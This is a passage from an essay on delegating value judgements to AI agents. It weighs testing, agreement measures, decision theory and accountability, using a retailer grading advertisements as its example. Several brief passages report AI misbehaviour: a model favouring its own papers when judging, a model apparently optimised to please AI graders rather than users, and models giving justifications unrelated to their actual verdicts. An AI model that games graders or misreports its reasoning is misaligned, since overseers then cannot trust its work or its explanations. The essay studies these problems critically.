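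Moor looked for evidence of competence mainly in the record of past decisions and the justifications given for them. A bettor can be judged on wins and losses, however good or bad the explanations, but justifications matter more when standards are fuzzy. It may be impossible to count how many of a professor's grades were correct, but a colleague can ask why one essay got a B and judge the answer.

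Moor's example of a computer that could pass this kind of check was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It used more than 200 rules, each with a conclusion to draw when certain conditions held. A doctor could ask why it had requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and so check its competence without knowing its whole record. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. Moor noted that experts disagree about some treatments, so the figure would be more informative if compared with the rate at which they accepted one another's recommendations.

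Moor used the same distinction against Weizenbaum, who held that a computer is an outsider to human affairs and must decide on grounds that no person should accept. He replied that an informed outsider can be competent, just as a computer that never catches an infection might know a great deal about treating one. McDowell's outsider, who has no sense of why shoppers resent pressure, is a harder case, because McDowell thought such a person would misjudge new advertisements. But that is at least partly a prediction, and the retailer can test it by comparing the agent's verdicts on new advertisements with the brand manager's.

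### Robbins's argument that evaluations are untestable

Robbins thinks that such a test could not show what we want to know. In *What machines shouldn’t do*, he argues that nobody can say how effective a machine is at evaluating. As a reason for not delegating, this seems to need three premises:

- To say how effective a judge is, someone must compare its verdicts with the right answers.
- Evaluations have no right answers that anyone can use for the comparison.
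- Nobody should delegate decisions to a machine without being able to say how effective it is.

The claim about right answers is too strong. Everyone at the retailer, including the trader who admires hard selling, could agree that an advertisement with an invented stock figure is not ready to publish. A grading agent that passes it has made a mistake, and testing on a few hundred such clear cases would expose a bad grader. Getting them all right would not show that a grader is good, because it could still judge borderline cases badly.

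Some tests of a judge don't need right answers. If an agent prefers page A to page B when it sees A first, and B to A when it sees B first, at least one of the verdicts is wrong, and we can tell without knowing which page is better. But passing such a test doesn't show that an agent judges well, since one that always preferred the longer page would also pass.

So we can often show that an agent judges badly, but it is much harder to show that it judges well. This is a problem for Robbins because the same is true of people. The retailer has no list of right answers to compare with the brand manager's verdicts on pushiness, and a university has none for its professors' verdicts. A rule against delegating to judges of unknown effectiveness would therefore also rule out the retailer's delegation to its copywriter.

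Robbins could reply with his other argument, that we assess an evaluation by the considerations someone used to reach it and that contemporary AI cannot provide them. People can give reasons, so the retailer could trust the brand manager without a score. But then the argument depends on reasons rather than testing, which is close to what Moor said about fuzzy standards, except that Moor added that a computer might one day give good justifications too.

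Language models can produce a justification for any verdict on request. MYCIN's explanations came from the rules that had produced its advice, but a language model explains a verdict by generating more text, which may not describe what led to the verdict. Sometimes this doesn't matter. If the grading agent points out that "Order tonight!" hurries the reader, the brand manager can judge for herself whether that is a good reason to reject the advertisement. But Robbins asks for the considerations the judge actually used, with good reason. An agent might reject pages for larger sizes more often than other pages and call each rejected page "muddled". Some would really be muddled, and no single explanation would reveal the pattern.

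The retailer could look for it by changing only the size on a page and seeing whether the verdict changes. This is easier with software than with an employee, who would remember the first version. People also give reasons that had little to do with their decisions, so the requirement is hard for them to meet too. Robbins's premise therefore looks less secure than it would have been for older image classifiers, which gave only a label, but a fluent explanation alone doesn't refute it.

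### Agreement as a substitute for truth

Most people who test automated judges compare them with experts and report how often the two agree. This rate can mislead, because two judges who accept most pages will often agree by chance. Suppose the brand manager and the grading agent each accept 90 of 100 pages and agree on 86. Two judges who each accepted 90% at random would both accept 81% of pages (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82%.

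Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the two judges' agreement is only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect.

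| | Agent accepts | Agent rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Brand manager accepts | 83 | 7 |
| Brand manager rejects | 7 | 3 |

The agent caught only three of the ten pages that the brand manager rejected. An agent that accepted every page would agree with her on 90 of the 100, a higher rate than this agent's, but would have a kappa of zero.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If both judges accepted half of the pages and still agreed on 86%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.72. Kappa also treats both kinds of mistake alike. Suppose the brand manager's verdicts are right and releasing a bad page is nine times as bad as withholding a good one. The agent's mistakes then give a total loss of 7 × 9 + 7 × 1 = 70, while accepting every page gives a loss of 10 × 9 = 90. If both mistakes are equally bad, with a loss of 1 each, the totals are 14 for the agent and 10 for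 accepting every page. Using the agent is therefore better than accepting every page in the first case but worse in the second, although its kappa is the same in both.

A deeper problem is that the experts may be wrong. Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, argues that using human agreement to test whether a machine judges better than people begs the question, because human judgement is fallible. Asking only wise people also begs the question, in a different way. Measuring features often associated with beauty doesn't avoid the problem either, because choosing those features already requires a position on what beauty is.

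He also describes how a score could rise without the machine improving. As machines get better at predicting our verdicts, we defer to them more, and our views move towards theirs. If the brand manager read the agent's verdict before forming her own, their agreement might climb from 86% to 95% over a year even if the agent didn't change. Chess players also learn from machines, but they can tell that the machines have improved their game because the rules decide who wins.

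The retailer can reduce this danger by having her grade the sample before she sees the agent's verdicts. Some danger will remain, because she will also have spent the year reading pages that the agent let through. Having her regrade some pages from before the retailer started using the agent would show whether her standards have changed, but not whether they changed for good reasons. She may have learned something, as the participants whose criteria drifted in Shankar's study perhaps did.

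Prewitt concludes that attempts to measure how well AI makes value judgements will never tell us anything worth taking seriously, but this is hard to accept for every kind of value judgement. He observes that we sometimes accept an answer because whoever gave it has the authority to decide, as when voters choose a president. The brand manager has this kind of authority over what "warm" means in the retailer's advertisements. If the agent consistently uses the word differently from her, it is wrong about the brand standard, even if its taste is better. But she has no such authority over whether it is wrong to hurry a shopper into buying a coat, and an agent that matched her verdicts perfectly would repeat any moral mistakes she made.

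### Whose agreement counts

An organisation can sometimes settle whose judgement counts by deciding whose standard the work must meet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, using Epoch's standard for its employees. None met it. This result would hold even if another employer would have accepted the same work, because the test was whether the work was good enough for Epoch.

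This is harder when several people share the authority. Suppose three managers each accept an advertisement only if they find it warm and not pushy. Anna finds it warm and not pushy, so she accepts it. Ben finds it warm but pushy, and Carla finds it cold but not pushy, so both reject it. Most of the managers think the advertisement is warm and most think it isn't pushy, but most reject it. If the retailer trained an agent on the majority's answer to each question, the agent would accept an advertisement that most of the managers had rejected. Someone has to decide whether the agent should follow the majority on each question or on the final decision, because either could count as "agreement with the experts".

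It helps to know why experts disagree before counting their votes. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recorded pairs of experienced researchers discussing their disagreements about proposals for AI safety research, then sorted the causes. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different factual expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Only 21% came from weighing or combining importance, tractability and novelty differently. The rest involved ambiguity about how far a proposal answered its question (5%) or something else (19%).

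A language model did the sorting, so the exact shares are uncertain, but much disagreement about a fuzzy standard seems to have nothing to do with values. If two managers disagree about a coat page because one of them missed a sentence, rereading it will settle the matter. If they expect different numbers of shoppers to complain, the retailer can wait and count the complaints. If they agree on both and still differ over how much pressure is acceptable, averaging their scores would hide a decision that someone with authority over the standard ought to make.

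### How well models match expert judgement

Baig and colleagues collected these discussions while building a test of whether models can tell which research proposals experts prefer. They had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

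At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers outside that pair shared the preference only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But agreement was 68% among judgements that researchers made after discussion and with strong confidence.

The final test included only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion, and it limited how often any one proposal appeared. This left 92 pairs. Other researchers would choose the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time. The other models scored as low as 41%, and none differed clearly from chance. If chance agreement is 50%, correcting for it gives (0.77 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.54 for the researchers and 0.20 for Fable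 5, which is close to the figure for the brand manager and her agent in the example above.

With 92 pairs, a score must differ from 50% by about ten percentage points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Fable 5's score barely did, and some proposals appear in several pairs, so even its lead over chance is uncertain.

The comparison somewhat favours the people, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models had not. The test also leaves out cases the experts found difficult. For the retailer, this would be like testing the grading agent only on pages the brand manager thought were obviously good or bad. A high score would be little evidence of how well the agent judges borderline pages, though a low one would be alarming. A model with better judgement than all ten researchers would also disagree with them, so the test could not tell it apart from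 a model with poor judgement.

Other results in the study make it unlikely that better judgement explains these scores. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and models whose probabilities changed more tended to score worse. Such inconsistency shows poor judgement even when there is no right answer to check against.

The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, although they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to focus on that. They had to justify their choices in about 100 words. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the justifications suggested that the question had driven the choice, compared with 5% when the questions were different. Baig and colleagues then hid the question, and accuracy on 18 such pairs rose by 17 percentage points. The sample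 is small, but the result bears on Robbins's claim about reasons. The models do seem to have used the consideration they cited, since removing it changed the results, but the justifications were useful mainly for showing that this consideration was a bad one.

In another test, a model judged finished research. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems, which ten specialists from US national laboratories had prepared. GPT-6 Astra judged the resulting 135 papers, checking each four times. Scientists agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research in every case, but with its verdicts on scientific quality only around two thirds of the time. How good the two-thirds figure is depends on how many papers each side thought were sound, because that determines how often they would agree by chance, which kappa corrects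 for.

GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine competitors, and it did best under its own judging. It found no violations in 11 of its own 15 papers, while the runner-up had six clean papers. It may well have been the strongest system, but a model could also miss the same faults when judging its work that it missed when writing it. The retailer would have the same problem if one model both wrote and graded its pages. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review by the blogger thezvi, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wants it. This is one reviewer's impression, but it is a reason to compare the grading agent's judgements with people's regularly, including on pages from a newer writing agent.

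### What changes when people supply a measure

Agents do much better at research when someone has turned the goal into a number. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten language-model faults that public benchmarks already measured. The faults included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (users getting round a model's safeguards). The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve several safety scores at once without much loss of general ability.

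The agents' best methods significantly reduced the faults and outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve the results. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not worked on, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger, so the agents had not simply learned to exploit particular tests.

The agents in Chen's study could try an idea, see the score and try something else, whereas a model judging a proposal in *TASTE* had to predict its worth from the text. Because the tasks differ in this way, the two results together don't show that agents can do research but cannot judge it. People can use a measure to see how well an agent is doing, and the agent can use it to improve. In Chen's study, people had still decided that deception was a fault and accepted certain benchmarks as measures of it. The blogger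 frmsaul (2026) makes this point about safety research in general in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, arguing that tasks with an easily verified number suit delegation, even to agents that nobody fully trusts, but that researchers still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

Results for "research taste" also depend on the proxy used to measure it. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, mention broader analyses claiming that AI now exceeds a human expert baseline in "experimental research taste". But when they compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist, the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

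*IdeaTaste* (2026) used later publications in place of a right answer. Six models read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, which the researchers compared with what people in those fields published in 2026. The proposals shared many tasks and methods with the published papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Because this comparison penalises a good idea that nobody else had, the researchers also asked experts to review proposals without knowing who had written them. The experts rated the proposals that matched no human paper lowest, which suggests that these were weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities, although the reviewers may share their field's blind spots.

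The retailer could do something similar by grading pages on how much they sell. Its agents would then have a clear standard and would probably become very good at meeting it. But the advertisement that claimed only three coats were left might sell a lot of coats. The retailer could include returns and complaints in the score to catch some of the harm, but someone would have to decide how many extra sales make up for one complaint. Making the standard clearer moves the value judgement into the choice of measure. A person has to make that choice only once, but a bad choice affects every page.

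### When better judgement outweighs different values

An agent can be worth using even if it doesn't match the brand manager perfectly. People hire financial advisers who charge more than they would like, because the advisers know more. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) sets out when this kind of delegation is rational. In its model, a principal has beliefs about the world and a utility function, which gives a number to how good each outcome is for her. The agent has its own beliefs and utility function, and the principal is uncertain about both. She should delegate if she expects the agent's choices to be at least as good as her own, measured by her utility function.

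In the model, how well the agent does depends on how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its *reach*, meaning the decisions and options open to it. The standard is the principal's own values, so the model doesn't need an independent truth about which pages are good, but it does assume that her values are settled.

Willingness to delegate every possible decision turns out to require a great deal. If the two share the same values, the principal must totally trust the agent. This means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity *X* to be at least *t*, she must expect the same:

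E[*X* | the agent expects *X* ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*.

If the principal's values may differ from the agent's, then under some further assumptions she must also come to share the agent's preferences once she knows its beliefs and values. Few principals could say that they would do so with any agent.

Delegating a limited range of decisions requires much less. Suppose Alice, who thinks rain is 50% likely, can pay 50p each day for a ticket that is worth £1 if it rains. On her own, she breaks even on average. The agent puts the chance of rain at 60% on days when it does rain and 40% on days when it doesn't. Its forecasts are far too close to 50%, and Alice would often disagree with it about how much to pay. But if it bets for her, it buys the ticket only on rainy days and earns her an average of 25p a day.

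Another example shows how different values can outweigh better information. A box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it and take the amount or leave it closed and get nothing. She opens it, because that earns her 2 on average. Bob can look into a different box first, which rules out one of the three amounts. If he decided for her and had her values, she would earn an average of 2.33. But Bob's own payoff from opening the box is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, with equal probability. When it is 4 higher, he always opens the box, which earns her 2 on average. When it is 3 lower, he opens it only if he has ruled out −5, which earns her about 1.83 on average. Overall she gets 1.92, slightly less than by deciding alone, because Bob's information raises her average by 0.33 but his different values lower it by 0.42.

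The options an agent has access to can matter more than its beliefs or values. In one example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice has access to three boxes, while Bob has access to those three and two better ones. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice earns 0.67 on average and Bob earns 1.90, so Alice gains from delegating to Bob if his fee is less than 1.23.

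One of the paper's examples miscalculates the value of delegating. Alice pays a cautious Bob $50 to decide whether to open a box that contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and the paper concludes that she should delegate. But Bob's choices earn her about $23 on average before the fee, so delegating leaves her about $27 worse off than keeping the box closed. The paper's scoring method leaves out the fee whenever Bob keeps the box closed, although Alice pays it either way.

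For the retailer, reach depends mostly on how many pages an agent can read. Suppose that 10% of the 2,000 pages a day are bad, and keep the losses of 9 for releasing a bad page and 1 for withholding a good one. At two minutes a page, the brand manager can read 240 in an eight-hour day. If she picks them at random, judges them all correctly and releases the rest unread, she catches 24 of the 200 bad pages. The other 176 add up to a loss of 176 × 9 = 1,584. The agent with a kappa of 0.22 reads every page but releases 140 bad ones and withholds 140 good ones, for a loss of 140 × 9 + 140 = 1,400. So even this poor judge does slightly better than a perfect one who can read only 12% of the pages. If the manager spent her day on the 200 pages that the agent rejects, she could restore the 140 good ones and reduce the loss to 1,260.

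These figures assume that the agent's mistakes are scattered at random, but mistakes that come from different values tend to cluster. Suppose the agent misses pushy pages because it gives little weight to pressure on shoppers. Suppose also that during a winter sale 30% of pages are bad, nearly all of them because they are pushy, and the agent catches only one bad page in ten. It then releases 540 of the 600 bad pages, at a cost of 4,860 before counting the good pages it withholds. The brand manager, reading 240 pages at random, would catch 72 bad pages and let through 528, at a cost of 4,752. Delegating the grading is therefore the worse choice during the sale, although it was the better one in an ordinary week.

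The retailer may not know how the agent will behave during a sale. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal who faces many similar decisions can learn from experience when to delegate. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning method moved towards the best policy. They add that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. The retailer can use a few hundred sock pages to find out whether its agent tolerates too much pressure, but it should not rely on trial and error to find out whether the agent overlooks wrong fire-safety information on children's nightwear.

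## Accountability arguments for and against delegating value judgements

Suppose the retailer improves its grading agent until it judges pages as well as the brand manager does. Some philosophers would still object to letting it decide, because nobody can hold software accountable. Other writers think accountability favours delegation, because outsiders can examine a written standard and a full record of decisions more easily than a manager's taste.

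### The argument from answerability

The main argument against delegation runs as follows:

1. Whoever makes a value judgement that affects other people must be able to answer for it.
2. An automated agent cannot answer for a value judgement.
3. Therefore, an automated agent must not make value judgements that affect other people.

The conclusion follows from the premises no matter how accurate the agent is. Robbins comes close to this argument when he singles out moral accountability as something people cannot delegate to machines.

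*What machines shouldn't do* argues that machines lack the moral agency that evaluating requires. If evaluating just means sorting pages into pushy and not pushy, it is hard to see why it requires moral agency, since the retailer's agent already sorts them as well as the brand manager does. But evaluating could also mean taking responsibility for a verdict, which involves being ready to defend it, withdraw it or make amends for it. In that sense the agent evaluates nothing, and its output becomes a judgement only when someone at the retailer adopts it.

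*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) makes the related argument that if nobody can hold machines responsible for their outputs, this limits when those outputs can give anyone a reason to believe something. The brand manager could still rely on the agent's verdict that a page isn't pushy, but perhaps only because of the agent's track record, as she would rely on a thermometer. She could not take its word for it, as she might take a colleague's.

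### Why software might be unable to answer

Most philosophers agree that current software cannot be morally responsible, but they give different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) collects several. Stahl argues that computers cannot reason morally because they don't understand the meaning of the information they process. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot gets its capacities from engineers and programmers, which undermines the autonomy that moral agency requires. Sparrow and Asaro point out that a computer cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

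These reasons are not equally strong. People disagree about whether language models understand anything, and humans also owe their capacities to genes and an upbringing they didn't choose. The point about punishment is harder to answer. If the retailer deletes the agent that wrote the coat advertisement, the agent loses nothing it cares about, as far as anyone can tell.

Vallor and Vierkant (2024) argue in *Find the Gap* that writers on AI have paid too much attention to whether anyone knows what a system is doing or can control it. People, like chatbots, often make up reasons for what they did, and if people had to know their own reasons to be responsible, few would be responsible for much.

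They follow philosophers who regard responsibility as a skill that people acquire and maintain through other people's reactions. They compare it to being a good mountain biker rather than to being lactose intolerant. When a shopper complains about a misleading advertisement, the copywriter feels ashamed and takes more care next time. This works because each is vulnerable to the other. The copywriter can mislead the shopper, and the shopper's resentment can hurt the copywriter's feelings, reputation and career. Software is not vulnerable in this way, and the people behind it are often too far removed from the shopper for the resentment to affect them.

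In their main example, a clinician misses a diagnosis and the patient is permanently disabled. Both the clinician and the patient know that the clinician must answer for the mistake, even if she never discovers why she made it. In another version, the patient uploads test results and an automated system makes the same mistake. The only medical professional involved checks samples of the system's output, on a team with engineers and data scientists. None of them has met the patient, and it is unclear which of them, if any, has to face her.

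### Dissent about machines and accountability

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue that a moral agent needs neither a mind nor free will. To them, something is an agent if, at a chosen level of description, it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. An agent is good if all its actions respect a threshold defined on observable features, and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold were "no false stock figures", the coat advertisement alone would make the retailer's writing agent evil.

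Floridi and Sanders compare automated agents to dogs. A dog that damages property is the source of a morally significant action, and people can correct or punish it without regarding it as responsible. People can likewise modify or delete a harmful program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they see it as an advantage that nobody then has to find a responsible human in every case.

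This gives the retailer a way to deal with a bad agent but does little for the shopper who bought the coat. She cannot modify or delete the agent. Someone at the retailer can, and she might want to ask that person why the agent was allowed to invent stock figures. Someone also set a standard by choosing the threshold. Johnson objected in 2006 that treating software as an independent moral agent draws attention away from the people who make and use it, and the shopper's position supports that objection.

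*Designing for Accountable Agents* considers how software could take part in accountability by giving accounts and demanding them. The grading agent could do much of what Bovens requires. It could report when it passed the coat advertisement and point out that nobody had given it access to the warehouse records, which would be a fair excuse. The retailer could then take away the agent's power to publish.

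But the paper also describes the remedies the public expects after a failure, including compensation and changes to prevent it from happening again. An agent with no money of its own and no authority over the retailer's procedures cannot provide these, but it can give information to the people who can.

*Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (Tigard, 2021) proposes that engineers build some devices to recognise and respond to demands for answers. A listener could ask a music app why it recommended a record and learn that the record label had paid to reach listeners with similar tastes. An elderly woman could ask her robotic assistant why the lights had dimmed, and it might answer that she sleeps better when night-time conditions begin at 19:00. Tigard distinguishes such answers from full technical explanations, which few users want. A shopper could similarly ask the retailer's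 website where the number three came from.

Tigard accepts that such a device would not be a moral agent, that its answers would differ from the answers people give one another, and that it might deceive its users. He therefore disputes less of the argument against delegation than his term "technological answerability" suggests. Vallor and Vierkant object that he treats an answer mainly as information. A shopper who knows where the false number came from may still want someone to apologize sincerely.

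The 2024 article *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* disagrees more directly, basing its case on attributability, a kind of responsibility that depends on whether an action expresses the character or attitudes of whoever did it. Tigard finds it implausible that a machine's behaviour could express its character. If it could, the coat advertisement might show that the writing agent is manipulative, which would give the retailer reason to distrust its other work, but the shopper would still have no one to question.

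Software can sometimes give an accurate account of a decision better than people can, so the claim that software cannot answer for a decision is false if answering means giving such an account. The claim is much more plausible if answering also includes making amends and being moved by the people affected.

### Whether the one who judges must be the one who answers

The argument against delegation also assumes that whoever makes a judgement must be able to answer for it. A weaker principle would require only that *someone* can, so the agent could make the judgement and the brand manager could answer for it.

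Vallor and Vierkant support the weaker principle with a third version of their medical case, in which the medic who receives the system's diagnosis also invented and built the system and is the only person who deploys it. The medic may have no idea why the system went wrong, but is clearly the person who must answer to the patient. They also describe someone who borrows a friend's car and parks it safely, but a passing driver hits it. The borrower did nothing wrong but still owes the friend an account of what happened and help in reporting it to the police.

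People also separate making a judgement from answering for it when they delegate to one another. An English jury may have to decide whether someone's driving fell far below what a competent and careful driver would do. This is a value judgement that can send a person to prison, yet the jurors give no reasons and nobody may punish them for their verdict. The legal system relies instead on the judge's directions and on a higher court that can overturn an unsafe conviction.

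A defender of the stronger principle could reply that jurors are at least able to explain their decision, even though the law stops anyone from asking them to. But the driver still gets no explanation. If it matters that people make the decision, there must be another reason, such as that they understand what prison would mean for the driver.

### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures delegate value judgements on a much larger scale. They often tell an agency to act in "the public interest" and leave its officials to work out what that requires. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on the American law that controls such agencies to consider when AI systems should help govern AI. Agencies usually know more about their subject than the legislators and judges who oversee them, and they sometimes drift from their original purpose. A company that delegates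 to a capable automated agent faces the same two problems.

American law deals with them through several restrictions:

- **Instructions.** Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance.
- **Reasons.** An agency must give its true reasons for a decision, and may not invent a plausible justification afterwards.
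- **Review.** Judges check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave reasons, even if they lack the expertise to say whether it decided correctly.
- **Participation.** Before making a rule, an agency generally has to announce it and let the people affected comment.

Congress can also take back or narrow the powers it has given. The courts can change how closely they supervise agencies, as the Supreme Court did in 2024 when it stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes that empower them.

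The retailer could copy most of this. "Warm, never pushy" gives the grading agent at least as much guidance as "the public interest" gives an official. The brand manager could reserve important questions for herself, such as whether advertisements may mention stock levels at all. She could have the agent record a reason with each verdict, review a sample, ask customer service staff to comment on new rules, and switch the agent off if necessary. Caputo suggests a similar division for companies deciding what level of risk should trigger a full safety evaluation of an AI system. An AI system could do much of the technical work and propose a threshold, while an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it.

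So a principal can delegate judgements she could not make as well herself and remain accountable for the arrangement. But the analogy fails in several respects, and Caputo acknowledges that administrative law does not fit many of the problems of governing AI.

Most importantly, officials are people. A committee can question them, they can lose their jobs, and they may be ashamed of a bad decision. Administrative law has therefore never had to rely only on whoever delegated a decision to answer for it. A defender of the argument against delegation could say that the system works because someone at every level can answer for decisions.

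The requirement to give true reasons is also harder to enforce against a language model, which can write a convincing justification that had nothing to do with its verdict. Caputo hopes that studying models' internal workings and monitoring their written reasoning could eventually give more assurance than we have with officials. That is possible, since nobody can directly inspect an official's thoughts, but these methods are still imperfect.

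The retailer also has nothing like an independent court. The brand manager writes the standard, supervises the agent that applies it, and reports to the board on how well the agent is doing. A shopper who thinks the standard is too lax has no judge to appeal to unless the advertisement breaks the law.

When governments automate decisions, discretion often moves from officials to the managers and computer experts who turn policy into software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports research by Bovens and Zouridis on this change. A police officer can let a speeding driver off with a warning, but a speed camera treats every driver alike. The people who design the system decide how to treat whole classes of drivers they never meet, a power legislators may not have intended to give them. The retailer's engineer who left the pass mark at 0.5 is in a similar position.

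### What the person who answers must be able to do

Naming someone to answer for the agent isn't enough. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline employee dealing with stranded passengers after automated systems cancelled or changed their flights. Ten years earlier, the employee could have telephoned the operations department and argued for a passenger. Now the employee can often do little more than confirm what the passenger already knows and recommend an app. The passenger knows it would be unfair to blame the employee, and the employee loses the chance to act responsibly. The retailer would create the same kind of job if its customer service staff had to apologise for the agents' advertisements without being able to change or withdraw them.

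A better principle would be that anyone who delegates a value judgement affecting others must ensure that some person can answer for it and has the authority to find out what happened, correct it and make amends. It limits how organisations may delegate but does not forbid them to. The 2026 article *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* reaches a compatible view through a history of artificial agents, from the bronze giant Talos and the Golem to early computers. It finds that these agents share limited autonomy, delegated authority and some means of override, and it places moral responsibility with people and institutions. There may not always be a suitable person to hold responsible, a problem known as responsibility gaps, although Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead.

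Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, assumes that AI systems cannot be morally responsible and that responsibility gaps do arise. But Gogoshin argues that blame is a flawed practice and that AI does not threaten the benefits people hope to get from it. Philosophers have said that blame deters wrongdoing, makes people more sensitive to moral reasons, prompts remorse and helps a community work out its norms. Gogoshin reduces these purposes to two main aims, getting people to behave responsibly and getting them to take responsibility.

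This argument is persuasive for plain mistakes. Connecting the writing agent to the warehouse records would prevent more false stock figures than anyone's remorse would. But suppose a shopper complains that "Only 3 left" is pushy even when it is true. She is helping to work out what the standard should be, not reporting a fault that an engineer can fix, so she needs to reach someone with the authority to change the standard.

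### Accountability arguments for delegation

Delegation can also make value judgements easier to examine. Before the retailer had agents, the brand manager could reject an advertisement because it felt wrong. To delegate the grading, she has to write down what she means by "pushy". The board, a regulator or a shopper can then read her criteria and object to them.

Outsiders can also test a system that scores everyone by the same procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a civil society organisation analysed the risk scores an algorithm had given 7,000 American defendants and reported in 2016 that the scores predicted reoffending poorly and seemed racially biased. Few individual judges leave a record that anyone could examine this way. Caputo adds that people can often correct a problem they find in an algorithm, which may not be possible with a person.

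However, the same case shows that this kind of openness can be limited. The algorithm was proprietary, and judges based sentences on its scores without fully understanding how it had calculated them. Written criteria are also informative only if the grader follows them, and the grader of medical conversations often did not.

Instructions can also have unforeseen effects. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka (2026) describes how Google added hidden prompts to its Gemini image generator to encourage diversity. When users asked for German soldiers in 1943 uniforms, the program produced a racially diverse group. But Google worked out what had gone wrong and explained it publicly, which people can rarely do with their own biases.

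Another advantage is that the retailer can store every page, verdict and version of its agent. If the brand manager is considering a ban on stock notices, she can rerun the agent on a year's pages (730,000 at 2,000 a day) to see how many the new rule would have rejected, which no copywriter could do.

But a replay requires the same system. Tigard cites Kroll and colleagues, who point out that some machine-learning systems update themselves after each decision, so even the source code and data are not enough to reproduce a decision. The retailer can avoid this by using a fixed version, unless it rents the model from a company that later withdraws it. Even a perfect replay would show only that the agent passes the coat advertisement every time, and someone would still have to judge whether it should.

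An agent can also treat similar cases alike. Suppose the retailer sells products for small outside makers, and ten editors check their pages. Four accept true stock notices and six reject them. If each page goes to an editor at random, two makers who submit the same notice will get different verdicts 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). A maker whose page fails could reasonably complain that the result depended on luck. One agent with fixed settings could give both makers the same verdict.

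Consistency is less valuable if the verdict is wrong. If the retailer ought to accept true stock notices, an agent that rejects them all treats every maker equally badly, while the editors would have let 40% through. The editors' disagreement would also have shown the brand manager that her standard had a gap. Using one procedure for everyone also doesn't guarantee equal treatment in every sense, because someone first has to decide which similarities between cases matter. Susienka discusses COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It more often wrongly rated black people as high risk and white people as low risk. The program's owner rejects many of the criticisms, and Susienka notes that much depends on which conception of fairness one uses.

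Finally, people often cannot explain their own taste. The brand manager, for example, may not know why one line strikes her as warm and another as cloying. It may therefore seem unfair to demand explanations from agents, and this is a good reply to anyone who would bar them only because their explanations are unreliable. But Vallor and Vierkant note that people can still be answerable when they have no reasons to offer. If I hit you without thinking, I can recognise your right to demand an explanation, apologise and try to change. The brand manager can do the same when a shopper objects to a judgement she cannot explain.

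The arguments for delegation mostly concern finding out how a judgement was made, whereas the answerability argument against it mainly concerns who will respond to the people affected. An organisation can use software to record how judgements are made and still require a person to answer for them.

### Susienka's argument from dignity

Susienka thinks that something would be missing even if an AI system always reached the same decisions as human experts. Her argument concerns high-stakes decisions by people, such as judges, doctors and citizens, who already have duties to those they are deciding about. It relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's concept of recognition respect, which we owe to people simply because they are moral agents.

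She argues that recognition respect requires someone to "bear the moral weight" of such a decision. A judge who sentences a defendant to life in prison should endorse that sentence for that particular person, aware of what it will mean for their life. An AI system cannot do this, in her view, because it lacks self-consciousness and emotion and does not share human vulnerability. A judge who only reports the system's output doesn't endorse the sentence in this way either. In both cases the defendant is denied recognition, even if the sentence is correct.

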